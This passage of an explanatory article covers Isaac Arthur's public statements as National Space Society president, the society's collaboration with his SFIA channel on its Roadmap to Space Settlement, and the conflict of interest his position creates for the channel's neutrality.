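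Two weeks later the National Space Society's *Polaris Dawn Astronaut Jared Isaacman to Receive Award* (2025) quoted Arthur. Isaacman, a businessman and the nominee to run NASA, had commanded two private spaceflights. He was to give a keynote at the ISDC in Orlando that June and accept an award for his Polaris Dawn team. Arthur said he was thrilled to have Isaacman at the conference and called his potential as a NASA leader "incredibly inspiring". The society later published a photograph of Isaacman at the event.

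Arthur also spoke for the society on May 22, 2026, after the twelfth test flight of SpaceX's Starship, the first of a redesigned version. He called the flight "a remarkable achievement" and said that each one brought reusable, large-scale spaceflight closer. The society's release also reported that the booster had failed to relight its engines for its return manoeuvre, and that the upper stage had lost an engine and could not carry out a planned relight in space. The upper stage did release 22 dummy satellites and come down in the Indian Ocean as planned.

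Arthur's other statements promote the society's own events. A call for entries to its business plan competition, apparently from early 2026, quotes him asking for plans that "address some part of the human expansion into space". The competition is named after the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, offers cash prizes and is overseen by the society's vice president of technology and entrepreneurship. In the National Space Society's *Astronauts and Space Leaders to Appear* (2026), Arthur welcomed speakers to that year's ISDC, held in McLean, Virginia, in June.

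Johnson made several of the larger announcements while he was chief executive:

- On November 6, 2025, he spoke for the National Space Society when it welcomed Isaacman's renomination to lead NASA. The society also quoted its chief executive, not Arthur, when the Senate confirmed Isaacman.
- On April 4, 2026, he congratulated the crew of Artemis 2 for the National Space Society after they left Earth orbit for their flight around the Moon.
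- On June 9, 2026, he and Skran commented for the National Space Society on NASA's choice of crew for Artemis III, a test in Earth orbit of the craft meant to land astronauts on the Moon.

Skran also made the statement on Starship's fourteenth flight, later in 2026, so Arthur does not speak on every Starship launch. The society doesn't seem to have a fixed rule about who comments on what. Arthur spoke about Isaacman as a conference guest, and Johnson spoke about Isaacman's nomination, but Arthur also praised Autry's nomination.

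In June 2026 the National Space Society urged NASA to move quickly on its commercial space station programme and to promise to send astronauts to the stations as soon as they were finished. The statement came from Grant Henriksen, who chaired the society's Policy Committee. In his own statements, Arthur expresses support but makes no comparable request for a specific policy.

### The Roadmap and the channel

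The society and the channel were already promoting each other before Arthur became president. The best example is an episode based on the society's long-range plan. The *NSS Roadmap to Space Settlement* (2018) sets out the milestones people would probably have to pass, and the barriers they would have to overcome, to settle space. It also argues for settlement. Its introduction calls a future in which people expand into space "vastly preferable" to one that depends on Earth's resources alone, partly because settlements elsewhere would improve humanity's chances of surviving a disaster.

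Arthur turned the first 12 milestones of the Roadmap into a 20-minute video on cheaper rockets, space stations, asteroid mining and defence, tourism and other commercial uses of space. The episode notes for Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur's *Becoming an Interplanetary Species* link to the Roadmap. The National Space Society then posted the video on its own site, also as *Becoming an Interplanetary Species*. It introduced Arthur as a winner of its award but did not call him president, which suggests that he made the video between March 2020 and March 2023.

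This gave Arthur a ready-made outline and a recommendation from an established organization, and it gave the society a popular explanation of a planning document that few people would otherwise read. Arthur has since become an officer of the society and sits on its Executive Committee, which must approve any new edition of the Roadmap.

SFIA's podcast description introduces its host as "National Space Society President Isaac Arthur". *Ecosystemic Futures*, a podcast about technology and society, also listed him as the National Space Society's president in *Isaac Arthur Part 1*, an episode about how space exploration might help safeguard humanity's future.

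The society does not appear to control what Arthur says on his channel. He owns SFIA, and his position as president is unpaid. The society's communications staff and officers review its public statements, but its corporate policies don't apply this review to an officer's private work. Arthur also supported space settlement long before he held any position at the society, so the presidency can't be why he supports it.

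SFIA is not a neutral source on whether people should settle space or how well the companies and agencies involved are doing, because Arthur is an officer of a group that campaigns on those questions. This matters more when he discusses NASA's budget, SpaceX or critics of settlement than when he discusses boron-based life or the end of the universe.

On a podcast recorded on August 2, 2024, Arthur joined the host, Rod Pyle, and their guest, Skran, to discuss *A City on Mars*, a book by Kelly and Zach Weinersmith that is sceptical about settling space any time soon (TWiT, *This Week in Space 122 Transcript*, 2024). Pyle edits the society's magazine, *Ad Astra*, and is the contact on many of its press releases. All three men therefore held positions in the society, which exists to promote what the book questions. They may have treated the book fairly, but a listener who wanted an independent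 assessment would need to look elsewhere as well.

### Invited talks

According to the current website of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur, Arthur has also given "guest lectures and presentations" at the US Air Force Academy, which trains officers; MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly on national security; and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization.

The site gives no dates, titles or subjects for the talks, so it isn't clear whether he gave them before or after he became president, or whether they were about space. The National Space Society's biography of him mentions his media appearances and his consulting on books and games, but not the talks. They are plausible, since institutions like these often invite outside speakers and don't always publicize internal events, but for now the only evidence for them is Arthur's own list.
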